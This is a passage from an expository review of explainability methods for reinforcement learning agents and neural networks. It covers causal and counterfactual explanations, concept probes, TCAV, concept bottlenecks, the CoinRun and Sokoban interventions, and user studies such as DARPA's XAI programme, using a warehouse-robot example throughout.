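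To answer "why", the module follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports only the first and last links. To answer "why not", it uses the equations to calculate when the other action would be best, and reports how those conditions differ from the present ones. In the published example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the calculated best number at that point is three. The module's answer is that a depot is "more desirable" because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

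That answer omits the one and the three, which are the most informative part of the calculation. It also doesn't explain why a barracks would serve the goal less well, even though a barracks also has a chain of arrows to that goal.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent. Three groups could ask about its actions and received either the causal explanations, a more detailed version of them, or simple statements that an action was likely to increase some variable. The fourth group received no explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction.

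| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Statements about one variable | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the people without explanations had learned almost nothing that helped them predict the agent. The causal explanations gave a modest but statistically significant improvement over no explanation and the simple statements. The detailed version was not significantly better than either.

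People also rated the causal explanations as more complete, satisfying and sufficient in detail than the simple statements. They did not report understanding the agent significantly better, although their predictions had improved. Their trust in the agent did not differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

This method needs records of named variables from the agent's training, but it does not change the reward or the policy. Someone must also supply the graph beforehand, which Madumal and colleagues consider a weakness. Like readable trees, the method is hard to use on a robot that steers by camera, because it needs named variables.

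A more serious problem is that the equations describe what usually follows from an action, not how the policy chooses one, yet the module presents these effects as the agent's reason for acting. Madumal and colleagues checked how well the equations match the policy by using them to predict the agent's next action. With the simplest kind of equation, they were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 83.8% on cart-pole, 68.4% on the lunar lander and 56.9% for a simulated walking robot. Madumal and colleagues attribute the last result to the walker's continuous movements, which their model can't handle accurately.

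High accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is correct. In the warehouse, an engineer would sensibly draw an arrow from pallets to collisions and might not think of daylight. The equations would predict nearly every detour from the pallets, and the module would give avoiding a pallet as the reason. This explanation repeats the false pallet rule, but it is more persuasive because pallets do cause collisions in warehouses. Clancey's causal account of MYCIN's alcoholism rule had a similar weakness.

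### The nearest situation with a different action

Another way to explain the detour is to show the supervisor a slightly different aisle 7 in which the robot would have driven on. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce such pictures for Atari agents. They call each one a counterfactual state. The method runs as follows:

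1. Give the agent the current frame and record the 256 activations in the layer just before it chooses an action.
2. Compress the activations into a code of 128 numbers, z₀, using a network trained to keep similar states close together.
3. Search for a nearby code z at which the agent would choose the other action, a′.
4. Have a second network, the generator, draw the frame that goes with the new code.
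5. Highlight the differences between the two frames.

The search in step 3 minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)).

The first term grows as the code moves away from the original. The second falls as π(z, a′), the probability of the other action, rises. The search therefore finds a small change to the code that makes a′ likely.

The generator also receives a description of the original frame, so it can redraw everything that should stay the same. In early trials it copied that description and ignored the new action. Olson and colleagues fixed this by training the description to contain as little information as possible about which action the agent would take, so the generator has to get that information from the new code.

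In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots. In the altered picture, which lacks one enemy, it would move right instead. Thirty people rated how real such pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 6. On average, real frames scored 4.97, the generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simpler generator 1.93.

Olson and colleagues then tested whether the pictures help people find a faulty agent. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from it. With extra training, the faulty agent scored almost as well as the normal one. Sixty people without expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which was faulty and which of four objects it could not see. They then studied 20 explanations, saw a tally of their own answers and decided again. Half saw counterfactual states, and the others saw the most similar recorded frame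 in which the agent had acted differently, chosen from 25 million.

| | Chose the faulty agent, before | Chose the faulty agent, after |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Most similar recorded frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

After the videos, nobody in the first group named the hidden ship, although guessing among four objects would be right a quarter of the time. After seeing the counterfactual states, 60% named it. These pictures contained a strong clue, because the ship never moved in any made for the blind agent.

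The recorded frames were all real but often differed from the original in many ways at once, which confused people. One passage of the paper reports a significant improvement for this group too, but the paper's counts show a fall that was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that people can use such pictures to find a fault, though it covers only one fault in one game. The result also depended on the researchers doubling one of the generator's settings for the blind agent so that the changes would be easy to see. An inspector who didn't know which agent was faulty would have no reason to adjust the setting for only one of them.

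The method works on a trained agent but needs its activations and a very large number of recorded frames. Olson and colleagues generally trained their generators on 25 million frames, though they found that 2.5 million were enough to produce meaningful pictures. Researchers have since tried to reduce how much access to the agent such methods need. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review that found few methods of this kind, describes a later one, GANterfactual-RL, that can work with any type of model.

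A generated picture can be obviously wrong, as when the generator drew two submarines in the game Seaquest, which never happens in the game. A picture can also look right and still be a false explanation. The search guarantees that the agent would choose the other action given the new activations, but the generator only approximates a frame to match them. The module should therefore run the agent on the finished picture to check that the action changes.

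The generator also learns from records in which some things, such as the pallet and the daylight, nearly always occur together. If asked for a picture of aisle 7 in which the robot drives on, it might well remove both. The picture would be realistic and the robot would drive on, but the supervisor would probably attribute the change to the pallet. To check, she would need two more pictures, each with only one of them removed.

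### Training an agent to answer questions

Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, argues for designing the agent to answer questions from the start. The system, QDIN, is a network that takes a question and the current state, and sends the question to a part designed for that type. One part marks every square the agent can reach within a given number of steps, another finds routes and distances, a third compares options, and a fourth picks the agent's actions. Unlike Love and colleagues' add-on for a household robot, QDIN has to learn to answer during training, from correct answers calculated with the rules of the simulated world.

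The tests used small grid worlds with obstacles, in which every action has a fixed result. Zakershahrak trained the network to act, to answer questions, or to do both:

| Training | Overlap with the truly reachable squares | Average error in distance | Correct comparisons | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.31 |
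| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% | 0.82 |

The combined training made the answers much more accurate but reduced reward by a fairly small amount. QDIN can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, and it reached 95% accuracy when it answered only 80% of the questions. The experiments included no user study, so they don't show whether the answers help people. The largest world tested was a grid of 32 by 32 squares.

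Zakershahrak concludes from the middle row that a network needs different internal representations for knowing about its world and for acting in it. A network that marked the reachable squares almost perfectly still acted badly, so an explainability module's correct answers about the world may have nothing to do with the agent's choice of action. A warehouse robot built this way could correctly report that it can reach the packing station through aisle 7, and then take a detour because of the daylight. If the supervisor asked it to rank the two routes, she might learn that it ranked the detour first, but she couldn't ask why, because QDIN has no question type for reasons.

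## Concepts and plans inside trained networks, from 2018

The supervisor's fourth question, what the robot has learned to treat as a blocked aisle, is about the network in general, not one detour. To answer it, a module has to find concepts in the network's activations, which are unlabeled. A layer may produce thousands of numbers for each camera image, and a concept such as "pallet" can be spread over many of them.

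### A concept as a direction

If a layer had only two activations, each image would be a point on a sheet of graph paper. If the images with pallets lay mostly towards one corner, a straight line could separate them from the rest, and images would become more pallet-like in the direction at right angles to the line, towards that corner. The same geometry works with thousands of activations. Probes are small models that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds the dividing line.

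Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used linear probes to measure how much a concept matters to a classifier. Their method is called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To find out whether stripes matter when a classifier recognises zebras, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.
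2. Run the classifier on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its dividing line, v, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photo x, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v.
5. Report the share of zebra photos for which the score would rise.

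The quantity in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) stands for the photo's activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score. The gradient ∇h gives the effect on that score of a small increase in each activation. With two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The zebra score would rise, so this photo counts towards the result:

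TCAV score = (zebra photos with S(x) > 0) ÷ (all zebra photos).

A score of 0.9 means a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the photos. It doesn't measure the size of the increase, because the method counts only the sign of S.

Any two sets of photos will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. In two widely used image classifiers, the concepts that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

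Kim and colleagues tested the method against a known answer by printing captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. All four networks recognised cabs from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people tried to work out the same thing from saliency maps. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

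TCAV's results depend heavily on the example photos. When the researchers sorted photos of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO photos. In the warehouse, if every pallet photo came from aisle 7 with the dock door open, the "pallet" direction would partly represent daylight, and TCAV might report that pallets matter even if the network was responding to daylight. The engineers could avoid this by adding photos of pallets under electric light. They could also train the probe to separate pallets from daylight, a variant that Kim and colleagues recommend for related concepts.

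### Concept bottlenecks

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is a sign of more severe disease, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight, but TCAV can only measure the problem, not correct it.

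Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a network that accepts corrections to its concepts. It first predicts a list of concepts from the input and then predicts the output from that list alone:

input x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → output ŷ = f(ĉ).

One of their networks first estimates ten concepts from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then uses them to grade arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the network recalculates the grade. She can also check what grade it would give if the joint were not narrowed. To train the network, the developers need every image labeled with its concepts as well as its grade.

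There are three ways to train the two stages. Independent training fits f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits f to the concepts that g predicts. Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 concepts such as wing colour:

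| Training | X-ray error (typical size, in grades) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck didn't worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. Correcting just two predicted concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from stored labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a radiologist would choose what to correct.

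A bottleneck can fail if the concepts carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. Each predicted concept is a number, and joint training can lead the network to encode other information in its exact value. Suppose a warehouse robot's "pallet" concept comes out as 0.9 in daylight and 0.8 without it, and f turns the robot off the aisle only when the value is above 0.85. The supervisor's screen shows "pallet: yes" in both cases, so she would conclude that pallets cause the turns, when they depend on the daylight.

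One of Koh and colleagues' results fits this pattern. When they trained a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. They attribute this to concepts that had drifted from their intended meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same two data sets and acknowledges that results depend heavily on λ. Independent training prevents f from learning such a code, because f is trained only on true concepts. It also gave the best X-ray results when all ten concepts were corrected, though it did slightly worse than the other methods without corrections.

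Even without leakage, g may detect a concept from the wrong cue. A robot could report "pallet" whenever the dock door is open. This fault is easier to catch than the one in the original policy, because the supervisor can see that the screen shows "pallet" while the aisle is empty. Concepts can also make such shortcuts less likely. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept had appeared against many backgrounds during training.

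The list of concepts may also be incomplete, which reduces accuracy. Developers can recover the accuracy by adding a direct path from input to output, but then correcting a concept no longer has a predictable effect on the output, because the direct path may carry information about the same concept.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

For most networks, nobody chooses beforehand which concepts they will learn. AlphaZero, a chess program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to test whether it had still come to represent human chess concepts.

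The researchers trained probes at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. For a concept such as king safety, they could plot the probe's accuracy against training time and depth in the network. The plot shows when in training the concept became readable, and at which layer. A robot's developers could use such a plot to check whether its network had formed the concept "person" before they stopped training.

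The probes reliably reconstructed many human concepts, although the reconstructions tended to be incomplete. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts, and tracked how the weight of each concept changed during training. They treat these weights as a surrogate for the program's style of play. As with any surrogate, the predictions can match AlphaZero's evaluations even if AlphaZero bases them on something else.

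### Present or used

A successful probe can mislead in two ways. First, it may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. If the warehouse robot's network represents daylight and not pallets, a probe can learn to output "pallet" whenever there is daylight, and it would be right on 98% of the 1,000 logged approaches.

The network may also represent a concept that has no effect on its output. If the input is an image of the aisle, a probe might well read the colour of the shelves from an early layer, but later layers may ignore it. A probe's high accuracy shows only that the information is present in the layer. Koh and colleagues raised this objection to probes and added that it is often unclear how to change the activations so that only one concept changes.

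Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the activations and watching the output. In the warehouse, an engineer could shift the activations along the "pallet" direction while the door is shut. If the robot still drives on, that direction probably plays little part in the turns. TCAV is a partial test of this kind because it calculates the effect of a tiny shift, but a network can respond quite differently to a large one.

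### Removing an ability in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, intervened on an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new layout each time. The agent sees one image at a time, has no memory, and produces both an action and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level.

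The researchers grouped the activations of one layer into a few features. They labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Their interface then coloured the objects in each frame by how much they raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

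The agent failed about one level in 200, and the team could usually use the interface to work out why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, steered into it. The team explained these failures afterwards and picked the published cases by hand, so the explanations are weaker evidence than predictions would be.

The edits to the network did test a forecast. If a feature detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities alone. Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights so that it received the activations a without their component along the feature's direction v:

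a′ = a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v.

They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the levels it failed, by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

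The edits had the effects expected from the labels. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the agent uses these features to avoid these hazards. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose after the last edit, possibly because enemies can change direction.

It also shows that the labels were incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent, so the network must have another way of detecting buzzsaws. A module that monitored only the labelled feature could therefore wrongly report that the agent had not detected a buzzsaw.

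Labeling a feature also leaves the agent's goal uncertain. In CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin. Hilton and colleagues suspected that such correlations explained some odd scores in their interface, because a network can divide the credit between a coin and the long wall beside it in many ways. When other researchers later moved the coin, agents trained on the original game kept heading for the end of the level.

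Readable features also seem to depend on varied training. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The average share rose from 20% to 84% as the number of levels increased. Agents trained on 100 levels appeared to memorise them, and finished fewer than two-thirds of new ones. The judgements were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess the number of levels, so the team considers the link between varied training and readable features highly unproven. If it holds, a robot trained in one simulated warehouse would be less reliable elsewhere and harder to inspect.

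### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Concepts can also be about the future. In Sokoban, a puzzle played on an 8 × 8 grid, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that plays Sokoban well had learned to plan, even though its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves. By planning they mean forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and letting them guide what the agent does.

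The agent's network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. To get the correct answers, they let the agent play 3,000 games and recorded what it later did.

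Most squares are "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a probe either misses cases or raises false alarms. They also trained baseline probes on the board itself, to check that the probes were reading the agent's plan and not working out the solution on their own. For box pushes, the probes on the second layer scored as follows:

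| Input to the probe | Up | Down | Left | Right | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's activations at the square | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| The contents of the square | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.96 |

A baseline that was also given the eight surrounding squares still scored only about 0.4 for each direction. The agent's own future steps were somewhat harder to decode than the pushes, with scores of about 0.82.

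The researchers drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board, and these usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans grew over the agent's first few steps, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have trapped another box behind it. A moment later, the arrows showed a longer route that left the corridor open. The plans often had mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but most of these later disappeared.

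If the agent is planning, more time should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, and the arrows became better predictions of what it later did. During training, the agent started to solve extra levels when given this time at about the same stage as the two concepts became readable.

All of this could still be true of a plan that the agent didn't use. So the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move where the long route begins:

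new activations = old activations + w,

where w is the probe's direction for the chosen answer. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they added directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. They used 200 levels of each kind:

| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
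| Agent's path, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Disturbing the network at random can also send the agent the long way round, as untrained probes sometimes did, though their success rates varied widely. The trained probes did far better at almost every layer, and after the change the arrows usually showed the new route as well.

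Changing a plan could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent always failed because it immediately pushed a box onto the nearest target and blocked a corridor. When Bush and colleagues added the right move to its plan, the agent solved some levels that it otherwise needed extra time to solve. The effect depended on the layer, and at the second layer, changing only the box's route worked no better than adding a random direction.

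An explainability module with this kind of access could draw the warehouse robot's intended route before the robot moved, and an operator could change it. The arrows would show a detour by aisle 9 but not the reason for it, so the supervisor would need another method to discover that daylight had caused it. Sokoban also made the concepts unusually easy to find, because the network's activations line up with the squares of the board and the researchers could guess which concepts to look for. The researchers leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

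### Concepts that people did not have

Probes can find only concepts someone thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that were new to people. They used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and extracted candidate concepts from the network's representation of them, without labelling examples. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers later applied to language models, also work without labelled examples.

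Each candidate concept had to pass two checks. Schut and colleagues tried to teach it to another AI agent to confirm that it contained usable information, and they compared AlphaZero's games with human games to confirm that people did not already play that way. The concepts that passed had no names or definitions, so the researchers represented each one by prototypes, positions that show it clearly.

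Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied the prototypes. Schut and colleagues regard this work as confirmation that people can understand and apply such concepts. The result is notable for explainability modules because the machine's knowledge reached people without passing through an existing human term. But four grandmasters are a very select group, and they were studying a game they had mastered. A grandmaster might also find the right move for a different reason from the network's.

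Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, hope scientists can learn about subjects such as turbulence from trained models in much the same way. They warn that explanations that imitate human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding, and call for tests of whether an explanation corresponds to a real causal influence.

The warehouse robot's concept of a blocked aisle may not match any human word either. A module could show the supervisor scenes that the network treats as blocked, some with pallets and some without, but all with daylight on the floor. She would have learned the concept if she could then predict what the robot would do in new scenes.

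## Experiments with people who use explanations, from 2017

Asking people to predict what a machine will do in new scenes is a good test of any explanation. Many developers of explanation methods never asked users to do this, or ran only a small study of their own method, as with the husky classifier. In 2022, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies, still described such studies as rather sparse. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided much of the early funding for them.

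### DARPA's programme

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning and Aha (2019) explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that each development team had to build an explainable model and an explanation interface, then test the two together on people performing a task. The model could be a readable one, a neural network modified to produce explanations, or a surrogate fitted to a black box, as in LIME.

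Eleven teams worked on two kinds of problem. In one, an intelligence analyst has to decide which of a system's alerts deserve attention. In the other, an operator sends out autonomous vehicles and has to judge which missions they can handle. A twelfth team, mostly concerned with psychology, developed the measures:

| Measure | What the experimenters wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? |
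| Mental model | Can they predict what the system will do, and say where it is strong or weak? |
| Task performance | Do they make better decisions? |
| Trust | Do they rely on the system when they should, and only then? |
| Correctability (optional) | Can they find and correct its errors? |

The teams were to compare four conditions: the new system with full explanations, the new system with partial explanations, the new system with no explanations, and a standard system that could not produce any. The standard system matters because an explainable model may be less accurate than the best opaque one, and a team that tested only its own system with and without explanations would not detect that loss of accuracy.

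About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides (Turek, 2021). Some 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, typically as paid workers on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases, but several experiments outside the programme suggest the opposite. The slides don't include the data behind any of these findings.

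Druce and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, drew lessons from their own part of the programme. An agent that played Amidar well was brittle, so its high score was a poor guide to how it would cope with changes. People who watched agents formed their own mental models of how the agents worked. These models were often wrong, and people held on to them. Druce and colleagues also had people team up with an AI in StarCraft II but give no effect sizes for that study.

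An explanation has to be true, and it also has to replace any theory people already have. The warehouse supervisor may have watched the robot go round pallets for months and formed her own theory about why before anyone tells her about the daylight.

### Saliency maps, reward bars, or both

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, compared two of the methods for explaining a single action. They divided 124 people with no background in AI into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation.

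Everyone watched the same agent play a simple war game. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects, such as enemy forts and friendly cities, and had to choose which to attack. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and, in three of the groups, the explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked.

The researchers marked these descriptions against four ideas, worth 25% each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

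Reward bars and saliency maps revealed different things. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random because it was made to try out actions. It no longer did so unless it had no other option, but its forecasts still included large penalties for harming friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. All eight people who noticed this flaw had seen the reward bars. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed, ten had seen saliency maps.

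People who saw reward bars found the explanations more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps, and didn't reliably predict the agent's actions better. At three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both explanations was the least accurate and the group that saw neither was the most accurate. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations could guess that from the screen, while people with both tried to combine several factors and guessed wrong.

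Reward bars did help people predict one odd habit of the agent, which ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. In the three situations with an enemy tank, the two groups with reward bars made the best predictions, because the bars showed how many points the agent expected from other targets. At two other decisions, no group did better than random guessing. Anderson and colleagues point out that adding up all 14 decisions would have cancelled out these differences. No group's predictions improved over the session.

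The experiment can't fully separate the benefit of combining explanations from the difficulty of handling too much material. People in the combined group could open four rows of saliency maps, compared with one row for people who saw only maps, and everyone had eight minutes for each decision after the first. A better interface might have kept the benefits of both methods without overwhelming people.

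### After-action review

The same group at Oregon State University then tried changing the agent. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) suspected that people had trouble forming a coherent picture of an agent without an explicit model of its world. They built an agent with such a model for a StarCraft II game. It planned by searching through possible moves and replies, so people could be shown the futures it had considered.

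In a study with 22 students, half saw this search and half saw an explanation without it. Those who saw the search made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. This is a good sign that people were using the explanation, but the counts don't measure how many statements were correct.

Dodge and colleagues also noticed that participants had to invent a way of studying the agent while they were studying it. They borrowed a procedure from the US Army, which developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. Their version has a facilitator, who runs the session, and one or more assessors, who judge the agent:

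1. The facilitator explains the setting and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor states what did happen.
5. An assessor explains why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what the decision has taught them.
7. After the last decision, an assessor writes down what they have learned overall.

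In practice, the researchers asked people to predict the action first, so that they would not simply go along with whatever the agent did.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether the procedure helps people find flaws. The 65 participants had experience of strategy games but none of AI. All watched the StarCraft II agent lose a game and saw the same explanation of two of its decisions. The explanation showed five of the 20 actions the agent had considered, the states it expected to follow, and its estimated chance of winning for each. Thirty-three participants worked with the after-action questions and 32 without them.

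The two explanations contained ten known bugs, all based on mistakes that the agent had made naturally. In one bug, the agent predicted two new soldiers from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, it gave one purchase an above 99% chance of winning and a nearly identical purchase a 0.1% chance.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
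| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that matched a bug) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure nearly tripled recall, and each of the ten bugs was found by more people with the procedure than without it. Still, people who used it missed most of the bugs, and about four in five of their reports did not match any of the ten. Some of the unmatched reports may have been reasonable complaints about the agent's strategy, since people were told in the tutorial, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

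Both groups had explanations, so the experiment measures only what the procedure adds to them. The procedure had people answer more questions, let them label the problems they found, and required them to finish one part of the explanation before starting the next. Any of these changes might account for much of the gain.

The researchers had also picked two decisions that contained bugs and exaggerated the bugs that were hard to see. An operator reviewing a real agent has to choose which decisions to examine from thousands, most of them unremarkable. HIGHLIGHTS could help, but it can miss an important moment that the agent itself does not rate as important.

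### Explanations that make people accept errors

Khanna and colleagues told participants to look for problems. People who get advice from an AI usually have another task to do, and may treat an explanation as one more reason to accept the advice.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in a series of experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either how it calculated its price or only the result. People were best at predicting the model's output when it used two features and they could see the calculation. But seeing the calculation did not make people follow the model more closely when it was right, and it made them worse at noticing when it was badly wrong.

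In one experiment, a model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw only the model's price corrected for this better than people who could also see its calculation, apparently because the numbers distracted them from how unusual the apartment was. This result is troubling for interpretable models because the explanation showed exactly how the model calculated the price.

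In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to catch the other's mistakes. About 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. AI advice often improved their accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further. People accepted the advice more often when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

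An average can conceal this effect. Suppose an explanation changes how often an operator accepts advice, and that anyone who rejects wrong advice then makes the right decision. With invented numbers:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 85% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 50% | 80% |
| Right decisions in 100, if the AI is right 80 times | 78 | 80 |
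| Right decisions in 100, if the AI is right 60 times | 71 | 65 |

In the third row, the explanation seems to help slightly, even though overreliance rises from 50% to 80%. The same explanation does harm if the AI is used where it makes more mistakes. A firm that tested its warehouse module only on the day shift would see the small gain but miss the harm on a night shift where the AI makes more mistakes.

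*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved choosing between options. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well the people and AI did together.

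This average covers very different explanations and tasks, so it doesn't rule out large benefits in some of them. Haag, in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes some studies that report improvements and others that find little effect or harm.

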